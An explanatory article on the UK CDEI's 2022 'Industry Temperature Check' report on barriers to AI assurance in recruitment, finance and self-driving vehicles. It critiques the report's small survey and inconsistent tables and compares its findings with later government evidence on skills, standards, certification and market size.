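# The UK "Industry Temperature Check" on AI assurance (December 2022)

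## What was the Industry Temperature Check, and how was it made?

*Industry temperature check* (2022) is a report by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) on what keeps companies from checking whether their AI systems are trustworthy and what would help them do it. The CDEI published it as a PDF on 7 December 2022 and as a web page the next day. Companies in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles named a lack of knowledge and skills among their most pressing obstacles. Many also reported weak demand for such checks, confusion about which methods and standards to use, and reluctance to spend money before they knew what future regulation would require.

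The Industry Temperature Check was, as its title suggests, a quick gauge of industry opinion. Over about nine months, the CDEI collected views at meetings, in interviews and through a survey with 41 respondents. Paul Scully, then minister for tech and the digital economy, launched the result at a conference of techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, as techUK's *Digital Ethics Summit 2022* (2022) records.

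### What AI assurance means

Suppose a recruitment agency buys software that ranks CVs, and the vendor promises that the ranking is fair to applicants of every background. The applicants know even less about the software than the agency, which did not build it, has not seen its training data, and may employ nobody who could judge the promise. AI assurance is the work of measuring how such a system behaves, evaluating the results, and telling the people who depend on it whether it is trustworthy.

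The CDEI used a similar case in its 2021 blog post *The need for effective AI assurance*, which also compares AI assurance to food safety. A shopper who buys a ready meal cannot test it for bacteria, so she relies on food-safety standards, and the supermarket relies on checks in factories and on farms. The CDEI wrote that a comparable system for AI was only emerging, and that although some companies had begun to sell assurance services, their efforts were fragmented.

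The model comes from accountancy, where an assurance engagement has five elements. The extended version of the CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) lists them as a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. In the agency's case, the vendor would be the responsible party, an outside firm would do the checking, and the agency would use the result. They would have to agree on what the firm would check (for example, the ranking of applicants rather than the security of the database) and on what counts as fair. Without agreed criteria, the firm can describe what the software does but has nothing to judge it against.

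The CDEI also distinguished trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or reject one that does. An agency harms applicants if it trusts a biased tool, and loses the benefits of a sound tool if it rejects it. Assurance is meant to make people's trust match how trustworthy a system is, which is why the CDEI wrote of "justified trust" and did not treat public confidence as a good in itself.

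Several assurance techniques recur in the CDEI's work, and people often confuse the last two on this list:

- In an impact assessment, an organisation works through questions about whom a system might affect and how, usually before putting it to use.
- A performance test is a comparison of the system's results with numerical targets that the testers fixed beforehand.
- For a bias audit, the auditor submits inputs and studies the outputs, for example by entering two CVs of equal merit, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name.
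- Conformity assessment covers the testing, inspection and certification that show, before a product reaches the market, that it meets the expectations its supplier has claimed or someone else has specified.
- Certification is an independent body's formal statement that a product, service, organisation or person has met a standard.
- Accreditation is official recognition that the bodies doing the testing, inspecting or certifying are competent to do it.

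The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), for instance, accredits laboratories that test for asbestos. A certificate for the CV software would therefore be worth more to the agency if UKAS or a similar body had vetted the certifier.

These techniques require different amounts of judgement. The CDEI gave the example of the Canadian government's impact assessment for automated decisions, a questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. Someone has to decide how to answer them. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement, requires the least judgement, but it works only when they can state the requirement exactly. The CDEI gave fairness as an example of where it fails, so our recruitment agency could buy several weaker kinds of evidence that its software is fair, but not a proof.

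### The CDEI and the 2021 roadmap

The government set up the CDEI in 2018. Its early work, as the CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) recalls, included research on online targeting and on bias in algorithmic decision-making. In September 2021 its role changed. John Whittingdale (2021), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, gave it the primary task of "operationalising government's data and AI policy". He left it as an expert committee without a statutory basis, and said that the government would not require it to report to Parliament separately from its parent, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The government's website files the temperature check under "Independent report". The label needs some caution, since the CDEI was by then asking companies about a policy that it had the job of delivering.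 (It later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.)

The CDEI's work on assurance began in 2020 and included four pilots that researchers at University College London ran with companies. Its main product was *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, which it published on 8 December 2021 to meet a commitment in the government's National AI Strategy. "Ecosystem" here means everyone whose work assurance depends on: the companies that build and buy AI, the firms that check it, standards bodies, regulators, accreditation bodies and outside researchers.

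The CDEI started from two problems. The information problem is finding out reliably whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is then passing the evidence on at a level its users can follow. For example, a statistician might establish that the CV software ranks men and women at similar rates, but write this up in a document that a hiring manager cannot use. The CDEI then named six areas that needed work.

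| Priority area | The state of things in 2021, according to the CDEI | What the CDEI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Limited, and mostly about risks to reputation | Companies that understand the risks of AI and know which ones they answer for |
| Market | New, fragmented and mostly serving developers | Action by government, regulators and companies to fill gaps in skills and incentives |
| Standards | A crowded field, often without the kinds that assurance needs | Common ways of measuring risk, and standards for managing AI systems |
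| Professionalisation | No clear model for an assurance profession | Routes into one, built by professional and accreditation bodies |
| Regulation | Promising efforts by individual regulators | Regulators' concerns turned into guidelines that someone can check |
| Independent research | Weak links between researchers and industry | More room for outside researchers to study risks and develop techniques |

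Of the six, the CDEI discussed demand most frankly. Companies were mainly buying assurance on the issues most likely to embarrass them, and the CDEI warned that this invited "ethics washing", in which a company picks the checks that make it look good. More demand alone would not fix this, because a vendor that pays for its own audit and chooses the scope has a reason to avoid awkward questions. The CDEI concluded that someone, not necessarily a regulator, would have to define what assurance must cover.

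In the roadmap, the CDEI also said it wanted the UK to have a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", or by December 2026. It set no criteria for "thriving", but said the industry could be worth several billion pounds if it grew as British cyber security had. In 2019, that sector employed 43,000 people full-time and added almost £4 billion to the economy.

### From the roadmap to the report

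The temperature check came a year after the roadmap. The CDEI had launched its AI Assurance Programme to deliver the roadmap, and it describes the report as the outcome of the programme's first year, which it spent finding out how far companies were engaging with assurance. By 2022 the CDEI had already written that demand was weak, skills were short and the standards field was crowded. Companies then told it much the same, which was useful support, but the people asking the questions already held that view.

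On 18 July 2022, while the work was under way, the government published a second policy document, DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). DCMS planned to leave AI to existing regulators, each of which would apply six principles in its own field: AI should be safe; it should be technically secure and work as designed; it should be suitably transparent and explainable; its makers and users should take account of fairness; an identifiable person or company should be responsible for it; and people should be able to contest its results. DCMS proposed to keep the principles out of statute at first and to let each regulator decide what a word such as "fairness" meant in its sector.

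Under such a plan, a recruiter needs different evidence from a carmaker, so the report works by sector. The CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022), the blog post that accompanied it, explains the choice of the three sectors. The main risk from AI is discrimination in recruitment, cyberattack and fraud in finance, and loss of life in connected and automated vehicles (CAV). The CDEI reasoned that sectors with such different risks would together reveal most of the barriers that companies in other sectors were likely to meet. This is plausible for barriers that depend on the type of risk, but less so for those that depend on how a sector buys its software or who regulates it. DCMS had promised a fuller White Paper before the end of 2022, but the CDEI was still calling it forthcoming in December, so the companies gave their views on regulation having seen only an outline.

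### The four sources of evidence

Two ministerial roundtables came first, in March and April 2022. One was for AI developers, and the other was for firms that sell assurance. The CDEI identifies the host only as the former Minister for Technology and the Digital Economy, presumably Chris Philp, who had signed the roadmap's foreword under that title. The roundtables were held to discuss how government could help an assurance industry grow, which the firms selling assurance had a commercial interest in.

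The CDEI then ran a symposium with techUK. *AI Assurance case studies*, a later techUK call for examples, dates it to July. People could attend online or at techUK's London office. techUK's *AI Assurance Symposium* lists three 70-minute sessions, on the techniques members were using, technical standards, and differences between sectors. Members gave presentations and then discussed what helped and what hindered them. An afternoon like this is a good way to learn how companies already practise assurance, but companies that had never heard of it were unlikely to attend.

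The CDEI also held semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but also asks follow-up questions based on the answers. The interviewees worked for start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and multinationals, in sectors that the CDEI says included finance, IT, healthcare, consulting, and HR and recruitment. This list, which may be incomplete, does not include vehicles. If no interviewees worked in that sector, the findings on self-driving cars rely more on the survey than the other two sets of findings do.

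The online survey came last. The CDEI's *Research into AI assurance methods* (2022) announced it on 10 October 2022, after what the CDEI called six months of significant engagement with industry. The survey was aimed at the three chosen sectors, and its 41 respondents picked the three barriers to using assurance techniques and standards that they found most pressing in their sector. The CDEI's *Privacy notice (Survey on AI Assurance Methods)* (2022), dated the same day, said that the CDEI would collect respondents' names, organisations and roles along with their answers, but would publish only anonymous results. It also said that the answers would be used in the next stage of work, which aimed to develop guidance. The CDEI had therefore settled on guidance as a remedy before it counted the replies. The finished report appeared just over eight weeks after the announcement, which left little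 time to chase more respondents or ask them further questions.

The CDEI used qualitative thematic analysis on this material. Researchers using this method read notes, transcripts and written answers, label passages that make similar points, and group the labels into themes. It suits mixed material like this and can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. It does not measure how common a view is, so the general findings are attributed to "many participants" or just "participants", and a reader cannot tell whether a given point came from half the interviewees or a handful of people at the symposium.

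The CDEI describes its methods on a single page at the end of the PDF. The report omits the number of interviews and how many people attended the roundtables and the symposium. It also does not break down the 41 survey respondents by sector, though the CDEI says the recruitment sample may have been smaller than the others. The report does not include the questionnaire, how the CDEI found its respondents, or the rule for converting their choices into ratings of high, medium and low priority.

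## What did companies say about skills, standards and demand, and has later evidence agreed?

Participants often described AI assurance as part of their organisations' existing risk management. Some had extended their procedures to cover AI's technical risks, which engineers can reduce by changing a model's design or data, and its governance risks, which require a change of policy or process. The technique they mentioned most often to the CDEI was the impact assessment, usually as a first step to identify which other checks a system needs. They also wanted the amount of assurance to depend on the system's risk. An impact assessment might be enough for a low-risk system, while a high-risk one would also need performance testing or conformity assessment.

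The obstacles they reported were more basic than this suggests.

### Skills

The CDEI found that staff in many organisations that build AI either did not know which risks are specific to AI, or knew the risks but not how to reduce them. Teams in organisations that buy AI were often unaware that they might have to monitor a system and show how well it performs over time. For example, if a recruitment agency's CV software does well in a bias test at the time of purchase, the agency still knows little about how the software will treat different applicants for different jobs two years later.

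Many managing directors and partners did not fund responsible AI because they had never come across the idea. Participants thought a business case with a clear return on investment would persuade these leaders, but a company that has not yet hired a specialist lacks the person best able to write one.

In 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over this work, published a report based on far more evidence. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* combines an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior business leaders in the CDEI's three sectors, focus groups with 35 members of the public, and an economic analysis of the assurance market. The consultancy DG Cities ran the survey and the interviews.

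The best-known result is that only 44% of leaders already using AI felt comfortable demonstrating that their systems complied with UK regulations. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), the consultancy's own account, makes clear that the question concerned only this group, so the 44% is not a share of all 1,347 respondents. The reasons given for discomfort included poor understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), of assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance in general (48%). These answers support the CDEI's finding on knowledge, although the first may reflect unclear rules as much as respondents' lack of knowledge.

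Houghton and King also asked which techniques the leaders had heard of. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%) and conformity assessment (61%). The least familiar were model cards (37%), which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it works, and red teaming (35%), in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. The three most familiar techniques have ordinary business uses. A manager who has done risk assessments for a warehouse could truthfully say yes without knowing how to assess a hiring algorithm, so the 98% is weak evidence of skill. The low figures are more informative because those techniques are closest to AI.

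A company without the right staff can hire an outside firm, but those firms are short of the same people. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied the skills that AI auditors need, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports the results. Every audit role required knowledge of AI's risks and how to mitigate them, of legal and ethical compliance, and of the sector concerned, as well as the ability to judge a system's wider effects on society. Governance audits relied more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessments relied more on deep knowledge of complex systems.

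Assurance firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves, because the available courses were expensive and of little practical use to auditors. Existing certificates in AI governance, cyber security or internal audit covered parts of the job. The UK's occupational standards listed many of the individual skills, but didn't mention AI audit or explain how to combine those skills. There was no clear route into the work, and smaller assurance firms in particular said they struggled to attract and keep staff. The CDEI had described a skills shortage among the companies that build and buy AI, and the Turing research found one among the firms that check AI as well.

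In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government wrote that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, reports that on 18 August 2026 UKAS accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit AI management systems. The PECB scheme covers one kind of audit. A consortium launched in June 2026 has a broader skills framework among its first-year tasks, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

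### Standards

Some participants adopted technical standards as written. Others used them as a guide to what to examine, such as explainability or robustness, and then worked out their own methods. Those who used none told the CDEI this was partly because the field was complex and hard to navigate. Adopting a standard also took a lot of labour and money, especially for small and medium-sized firms. In the survey, however, the financial cost of standards came near the bottom of the list. Both could be true if the main expense is the staff time needed to follow a standard rather than the price of the document.

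Participants also complained that assurance providers measured things differently, so customers could not compare them. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply through the recruitment agency, that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and that the software picks exactly those 80 people. One auditor compares selection rates, finds 50% for men and 30% for women, and reports a bias. Another compares error rates, finds no mistakes in either group, and reports no bias. Both calculations are correct, so the agency needs someone to settle which measure suits the purpose, and participants hoped standards would do this.

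Evidence from 2024 suggested the situation was, if anything, worse. DSIT cited a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could result in harm. Assurance providers interviewed for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by the UK regulators' joint forum, the DRCF, stressed the need for technical standards and for accreditation against them. In *Where are we now with AI assurance*, an article from the chartered accountants' professional body, ICAEW, one practitioner said that probably more assurers were working out what they should be doing than were doing it.

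The main change since the CDEI's report is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It is the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation follows to control its use of AI. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement among the subjects the standard covers. A company can hire a certification body to audit its compliance with the standard.

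Two more standards apply to the certification body itself. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for certifying any kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) released on 7 July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. UKAS assesses certification bodies in the UK and abroad, and its assessors watch them carry out real audits.

Progress was slow at first and then fairly quick. In September 2025, UKAS named seven certification bodies that were close to accreditation and said 12 more were working towards it. The British Standards Institution was the first to be accredited, as BSI (2025) announced on 17 November. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced that it is accredited. UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications routinely.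 BSI reported that 26% of business leaders worldwide said their organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, although BSI sells certification against the standard and "taking steps" can include very minor actions.

These developments address part of the 2022 complaint, because companies now have an obvious standard to start with and can tell a vetted certifier from an unvetted one. But ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate could show the recruitment agency that its vendor has a sound procedure for finding and correcting bias without showing that the CV ranking is fair. To establish that, the two auditors in the example would still have to agree on how to measure fairness.

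Standards exist for bias audits, performance testing and risk assessment. BSI, for example, uses ISO/IEC 24027 to make its bias measurements consistent. But in 2025 the UK government found that many such standards were new and not yet widely used, and that hardly anyone certified assurance processes against them. It also warned that certification might imply a consensus that did not exist. Cost remains a concern too. The government pointed to the Common Criteria, an established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms did not seek it because of the expense.

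### Demand

Participants in 2022 strongly believed that assurance could give a company "a competitive edge". They told the CDEI that it could win customers' trust by showing that a product met ethical or legal expectations, and could catch failures that would otherwise make the news. Given that belief, it is odd that lack of demand was a high-priority barrier in two of the three surveyed sectors and a medium-priority one in the third.

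Many of the participants may have been selling assurance, as the assurance firms at one of the ministerial roundtables were. AI developers, who attended the other roundtable, often provide assurance too. Of the 524 firms that DSIT later counted as suppliers of AI assurance, 225 were developers, the largest group. Sellers have reason both to praise assurance and to complain that too few people buy it, so the same companies could have held both views. The CDEI did not report which kinds of company said what, so readers cannot check how much of the enthusiasm came from sellers. Their presence is a good reason to give less weight to the claim of a competitive edge, but it does not explain why demand was weak.

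The focus groups offer a better explanation. When members of the public judged whether a technology was trustworthy, they looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth, or a certificate or kitemark. They wanted details of the assurance only for high-risk uses. In 2024, DSIT found no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance in the UK, so a company that had paid for a careful bias audit had no simple way to show it to customers and gained little advantage from it. This also fits the CDEI's wording. Participants said that assurance *can* provide an advantage, which could be true even if it rarely had. DSIT found that most users of assurance still bought it to protect their reputations, much as the CDEI had written in 2021.

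Regulation also gave companies reasons both to buy assurance and to delay buying it. Participants named compliance as a key reason to use assurance, both with existing law, such as the UK's data protection rules, and with future laws, including the EU's AI Act, which they expected to require risk management and conformity assessment. But expecting new rules can also lead a company to wait until it knows what they will contain, because if it pays for an audit this year and next year's rules require a different one, it has to pay twice. Participants described considerable hesitation of this kind.

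The 2024 research found the same uncertainty, and DSIT reported that 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's approach and those of other countries. The regulators' review suggested that UK customers were increasingly looking to foreign laws when buying assurance, including the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. This supports what participants had said about compliance, that customers sought assurance where a law specified what to check.

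Many participants preferred third-party tools and services to internal ones because an outsider is impartial. But they doubted that these services were consistently good, and asked for certification or accreditation schemes to identify good providers. Members of the public in DSIT's later focus groups also valued independence. They cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and did not trust assurance provided only by a profit-seeking developer. However, developers know their own systems best, and an outside auditor may need the training data, the model or the records of how a company oversees it. The UK government noted in 2025 that companies often withhold these as commercially confidential.

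#### How large is the market?

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to estimate the size of the market. The estimate covered 524 suppliers: 225 developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 firms that specialised in AI assurance and 33 in-house adopters. Together they employed about 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy. An earlier government study had found only 17 specialised firms in 2023. DSIT took the difference as a sign of rapid growth, though some of it may come from a more thorough search. The 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 but also cites 161 UK-based assurance firms from the same analysis, without explaining how the two figures relate.

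The estimated gap between suppliers' turnover and what customers might spend was £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. This is consistent with the complaints about weak demand, because the gap measures possible spending rather than unfilled orders. The upper figure is almost five times the lower, so the estimate is better evidence that the market could grow than of how much it could grow.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* gives four reasons why the market falls short. The first is information asymmetry, where customers cannot tell a good audit from a bad one and so will not pay extra for quality. The second is positive externalities. When one company's checks make people more willing to trust AI in general, its competitors benefit too, but it alone pays for the checks. The third is uncertainty about the AI market, and the fourth is coordination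 failure, such as when every company waits for the others to settle on a standard. The first and fourth are similar to what participants had told the CDEI about inconsistent providers and the lack of a common approach.

In 2024 the government published a forecast that the UK's AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035. In 2025 it published a forecast of £18.8 billion for the same year. Frontier Economics reached the lower figure by assuming that the market would grow at about the same rate as in the previous five years, even if many of the barriers to assurance remained. That means growth of between 18% and 19% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. The higher forecast assumes that the barriers to adopting AI itself come down, which would increase demand for assurance. To reach that figure, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year.

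The 2025 roadmap uses the 2024 estimate of the market's current size, so its higher forecast doesn't show that the market did better than expected between the two forecasts. The roadmap gives no calculation for the new figure. Its foreword says "over £18.8 billion", which makes the figure a minimum, while the ministerial statement of the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), says "as much as £18.8 billion", which makes it a maximum. The lower forecast is easier to defend, although five years of growth in a very young industry is weak evidence for predicting the next eleven.

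More recent research has focused on barriers to growth rather than market size. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) concluded that a range of factors still limited both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

### What companies asked for

Participants wanted "concrete and operational guidance", especially on how to find the right technique or standard for a given system. They told the CDEI that the AI Standards Hub, a new website for finding AI standards, was a useful example, and asked for similar collections of assurance techniques that would show which ones suited which sector. Small firms wanted a library of free tools, instructions they could follow on a tight budget, and ways to work with universities or other organisations that had the expertise they lacked. These requests fit the complaints about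 skills and cost, but meeting them would do less to increase demand, since a free library mainly helps companies that have already decided to look for assurance tools.

Participants also asked for techniques that non-technical staff could understand and for established definitions of terms such as "fairness" and "explainability". Houghton and King later found that the government's term, "AI assurance", was itself a problem. Only 10% of the business leaders they surveyed preferred it, against 30% for "AI governance", and an interviewee at a bank called it "too woolly". When asked about barriers to understanding the vocabulary, 31% cited the lack of international standardisation and 26% the lack of clear UK definitions, while only 6% saw no barriers.

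The last request was for regulators to state which assurance activities would help a company comply with which rules. This would give companies a reason to buy assurance and help them choose it. The statement would need careful wording, because when Houghton and King proposed a guide to assurance terms, some business leaders worried that any technique it named would come to look compulsory. Companies working in several countries also wanted a map of the main international requirements, and participants suggested that governments could work together through standards bodies to align national and international standards.

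## How did the three sectors differ, and how reliable are the rankings?

The ratings come from the survey, in which each of the 41 respondents could choose only three barriers for their own sector. The CDEI points out that a barrier may therefore exist in a sector even if it has no rating there.

The table gives the ratings from the report's sector chapters, and a dash means the CDEI did not identify the barrier in that sector. The report's own summary table differs in two places, where its version appears in brackets.

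| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Lack of signposted best practice | – | High | High |
| Relevant standards not available | – | High | High |
| Lack of awareness of standards | – | High | High (medium) |
| Lack of awareness of techniques | Medium | High | Low |
| Regulatory uncertainty | – | High | Low |
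| No way to recognise assurance efforts | – | Low | High |
| Lack of guidance | – | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of choosing a technique or standard | Low | Medium | Low |
| Lack of international interoperability | Low | Low | Low |
| Complexity of the standards landscape | – | Low | Low |
| Financial cost of standards | – | Low (–) | Low |

Only lack of knowledge and skills is high in all three sectors, and lack of demand comes next.

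### Why the sectors differed

Recruiters use AI at every stage of hiring, from choosing who sees a job advert to suggesting a salary a candidate is likely to accept. Many buy these tools, so they employ few people who could test them. They may also assume that the supplier has already done so. This helps explain both the sector's high ratings. If nobody at the recruitment agency can tell that a bias test is missing, its directors will not ask for one, and the vendor has little reason to offer it. The CDEI found that customers were not asking either. Rejected applicants are most at risk, but they do not buy the software and may never learn that it ranked them.

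Recruitment also has no dedicated regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. Recruiters could not tell which of them would explain how to comply with future AI rules.

Finance has a dedicated regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and a long tradition of audit. In 2021 the CDEI also described model risk management, in which financial firms check in-house the models they rely on, as a crucial function in the industry. But participants did not know how to adapt these arrangements to AI. For example, an auditor can compare a loan officer's decisions with the bank's written lending policy, but a model that has learned from past loans may follow patterns that nobody has written down.

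Surprisingly, regulatory uncertainty is high in finance, which has its own regulator, and has no rating in recruitment, which doesn't. This is probably because banks already have to produce evidence for a regulator, so new rules could force them to change procedures they have paid for. A recruiter that has never had to produce such evidence has less to lose by waiting.

Some finance participants thought their existing techniques might be good enough for AI and were hesitant about new standards. This seems to conflict with the sector's high ratings for lack of awareness of techniques and for the absence of relevant standards. Different people may have given these answers, or the vocabulary may have confused them. In the 2024 survey by Houghton and King, only 10% of respondents in financial services used the term "AI assurance", compared with 21% in manufacturing, and several finance interviewees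 preferred to treat AI as part of risk management. A bank could test its models thoroughly as part of risk management and still report knowing of no AI assurance techniques.

Companies working on self-driving vehicles had a different problem in 2022, which was that they lacked a certificate or kitemark to prove to customers that they had carried out AI assurance. A CAV uses separate algorithms to detect objects, work out where they are, plan a route and decide when to brake, and each may need its own checks. The industry was used to safety testing, which fits its low rating for lack of awareness of techniques as a barrier. In 2024, DSIT also reported that some leaders in the sector knew about AI assurance from vehicle testing.

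The CDEI does not explain why demand was weak in this sector, though the lack of a recognised mark may again be part of the reason. This is still unexpected, because in 2021 the CDEI had predicted that the duty to deal with serious risks would drive demand more strongly in safety-critical industries. DSIT's later list of the main customers of specialised assurance firms included financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, but not vehicles.

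CAV respondents also gave a high rating to "relevant standards not available", although a public database listed more than 175 published standards for connected and automated driving. The CDEI concluded that respondents did not know about these standards. This may be right, but a company could know the database well and still find no standard in it for checking the AI component it is building. The CDEI did not report asking respondents which explanation applied.

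The sectors were also less distinct than the CDEI had intended. The CDEI chose finance for its risks of cyberattack and fraud, but the list of risks in the report's finance chapter starts with discriminatory bias and includes neither. Cyberattacks are on the list for vehicles. When Houghton and King interviewed leaders in finance and HR, both groups talked mainly about ethical risks such as bias and unfairness. If finance and recruitment share their main risk, the three sectors are weaker evidence about the rest of the economy than the CDEI supposed.

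### What 41 respondents can show

If all 41 respondents made three choices, they made 123 choices. There were 13 barriers and three sectors, so each barrier received about three choices per sector on average. If the sectors were equal in size, each had about 14 respondents, and one person was about 7% of a sector. One or two people could therefore have decided whether a barrier was ranked medium or high.

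The recruitment group was probably smaller still. Four people could have produced its whole column. If all four chose skills and demand, and for their third choice two picked awareness of techniques, one picked difficulty of choosing and one picked international interoperability, the five barriers would get 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 choices. That fits the published ratings exactly. The real number may well be higher, but nothing in the report rules out four.

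A "high" rating may also mean different things in different sectors. Finance has six barriers rated high, but each respondent could choose only three. If the ratings reflect those choices, at most half the finance respondents, on average, chose each of these six barriers, and probably fewer did, since some choices went to the other seven. Recruitment has only two barriers rated high, and every respondent could have chosen both. Without the counts or the thresholds, readers cannot compare high ratings across sectors.

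The respondents were not a random sample. Like the people at the symposium, they had probably heard of AI assurance already, so the survey may understate how many companies are unaware of it. Several respondents may also have worked for the same company. Even a random sample of this size would be imprecise. If 5 out of 14 randomly chosen people picked a barrier, the 95% confidence interval for the true share in their sector would run from about 16% to 61%.

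The order of the options can also affect which ones people choose. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, analysed an experiment in which about 1,350 American adults chose the three most desirable qualities in a child from a list of 13. Some saw the list in reverse. When "has good manners" came first, 26% chose it, compared with 10% when it came last. The share choosing honesty fell from 66% to 48% when it moved from third place to eleventh. They attributed this to people often stopping at the first acceptable answers instead of looking for the best ones.

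The CDEI's question had the same form and apparently the same number of options. Its published tables list lack of knowledge and skills first, but the CDEI has not published the order that respondents saw or said whether it varied. The effect was weaker among better-educated Americans, so it was probably smaller among the professionals in this survey. Position cannot explain the whole pattern, because "relevant standards not available" is listed last in the sector tables and still has two high ratings.

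The CDEI had published firmer numbers a year earlier. *New research reveals the most pressing opportunities and barriers to trustworthy innovation* announced a survey of almost 1,000 businesses. *Addressing barriers to responsible innovation* (2021) reported that 19% of the businesses that regularly used data-driven technology said a lack of in-house skills for ethical governance held them back. This confirms that the skills barrier was real, but a barrier that affects a fifth of companies could be the most common one in a sector, so a high rating doesn't mean that most companies face it.

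### Where the report contradicts itself

Two of the contradictions in the web version are too small to affect policy, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables against each other. Lack of awareness of standards is a medium priority for CAV in the summary table but a high priority in the CAV chapter. The cost of standards in finance is "not identified" in the summary table but a low priority in the finance chapter.

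A more important omission is "Relevant standards not available", which is high in both finance and CAV but missing from the 12-row summary table. The closing table, which matches the most prominent barriers with remedies, also leaves it out. Anyone who read only these two tables would see that companies may not know about existing standards, but not that relevant standards may not exist. A better catalogue would help with lack of awareness, and the CDEI recommended the AI Standards Hub for this purpose, but missing standards have to be written.

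The recruitment chapter has a similar fault. It discusses regulatory uncertainty as one of the sector's three key barriers, but the table just above does not rate it. Nor does the table rate "lack of guidance", although recruiters told the CDEI that they needed more guidance on their responsibility for the tools they buy. The text may draw on interviews and the table on the survey, but the CDEI does not say so. The PDF version, the CDEI's *Barriers and Enablers to AI Assurance* (2022), is missing the same row and leaves the same key barrier unrated.

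The CDEI's written summary also fits its table poorly. The CDEI wrote that lack of awareness of techniques and standards was "particularly prominent across sectors". In the table, lack of awareness of techniques is high only in finance and low in CAV, and lack of awareness of standards has no rating in recruitment. Lack of demand has higher ratings overall than either, but the sentence does not mention it. The emphasis on awareness supports the CDEI's next step, which it had already chosen, of providing guidance. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to rely on the table instead.

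Tom Whittaker soon reprinted the 12-row table of ratings in *Barriers and enablers to effective AI assurance*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, but left out the number of respondents and the CDEI's warning about the recruitment sample.

### Missing voices

In its 2021 roadmap, the CDEI included journalists, activists, research bodies and the people affected by AI systems among those who matter to assurance. For the 2022 report, it consulted AI developers, assurance firms and industry executives. It did not report the views of job applicants, borrowers, pedestrians or any civil society group that might speak for them.

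The CDEI did this deliberately because it wanted to know what held companies back. But the choice limited which obstacles could appear, since all 13 options describe something that companies lack or find difficult. None covers a company that refuses to let outsiders examine its system, or one that would rather not know what a bias audit might find. The list also has no option for two concerns that one woman raised in DSIT's later focus groups, where she asked who is accountable when AI goes wrong and wanted a trusted body to do the checking, "not the makers of this stuff".

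### The case for relying on the report

The CDEI wanted to know where its own work on assurance would have the most impact, and a list of recurring problems is enough for that. It never claimed to have measured British industry. A team deciding whether to work on skills does not need to know if 40% or 60% of companies lack them. The CDEI could also correct a poor choice the following year without much difficulty. It drew on four kinds of evidence, which guards against the weaknesses of any one kind, and it warned readers that the short list of barriers in recruitment might reflect a smaller sample.

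This is a good defence of the general themes, especially the finding on skills, which came up in the discussions and in all three sectors of the survey. It is a weaker defence of the differences between sectors. The survey was the only source the CDEI designed to identify barriers specific to each sector, and the CDEI may not have interviewed anyone who worked on vehicles. It also does not say whether the same people took part in more than one activity, so the four sources may not be independent.

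The sources also disagreed in places. Participants told the CDEI that the standards landscape was complex and hard to navigate, but in the survey this barrier was rated low in finance and CAV and had no rating in recruitment. Respondents could choose only three barriers, so they may have chosen more urgent ones. A follow-up discussion could have settled this, but in 2022 the survey came last. For the CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* (2021), a study of the opportunities and risks of AI, expert panellists completed a survey first, and the results informed a series of workshops.

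The CDEI could have removed many of these doubts by publishing the 39 counts. It had told respondents it would use their answers to produce "anonymous, statistical research findings", and a table of totals without names would have been consistent with that.

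## What did government do with the findings?

The CDEI ended the report with a table that matches seven barriers to remedies. It named nine remedies, and five of them already existed.

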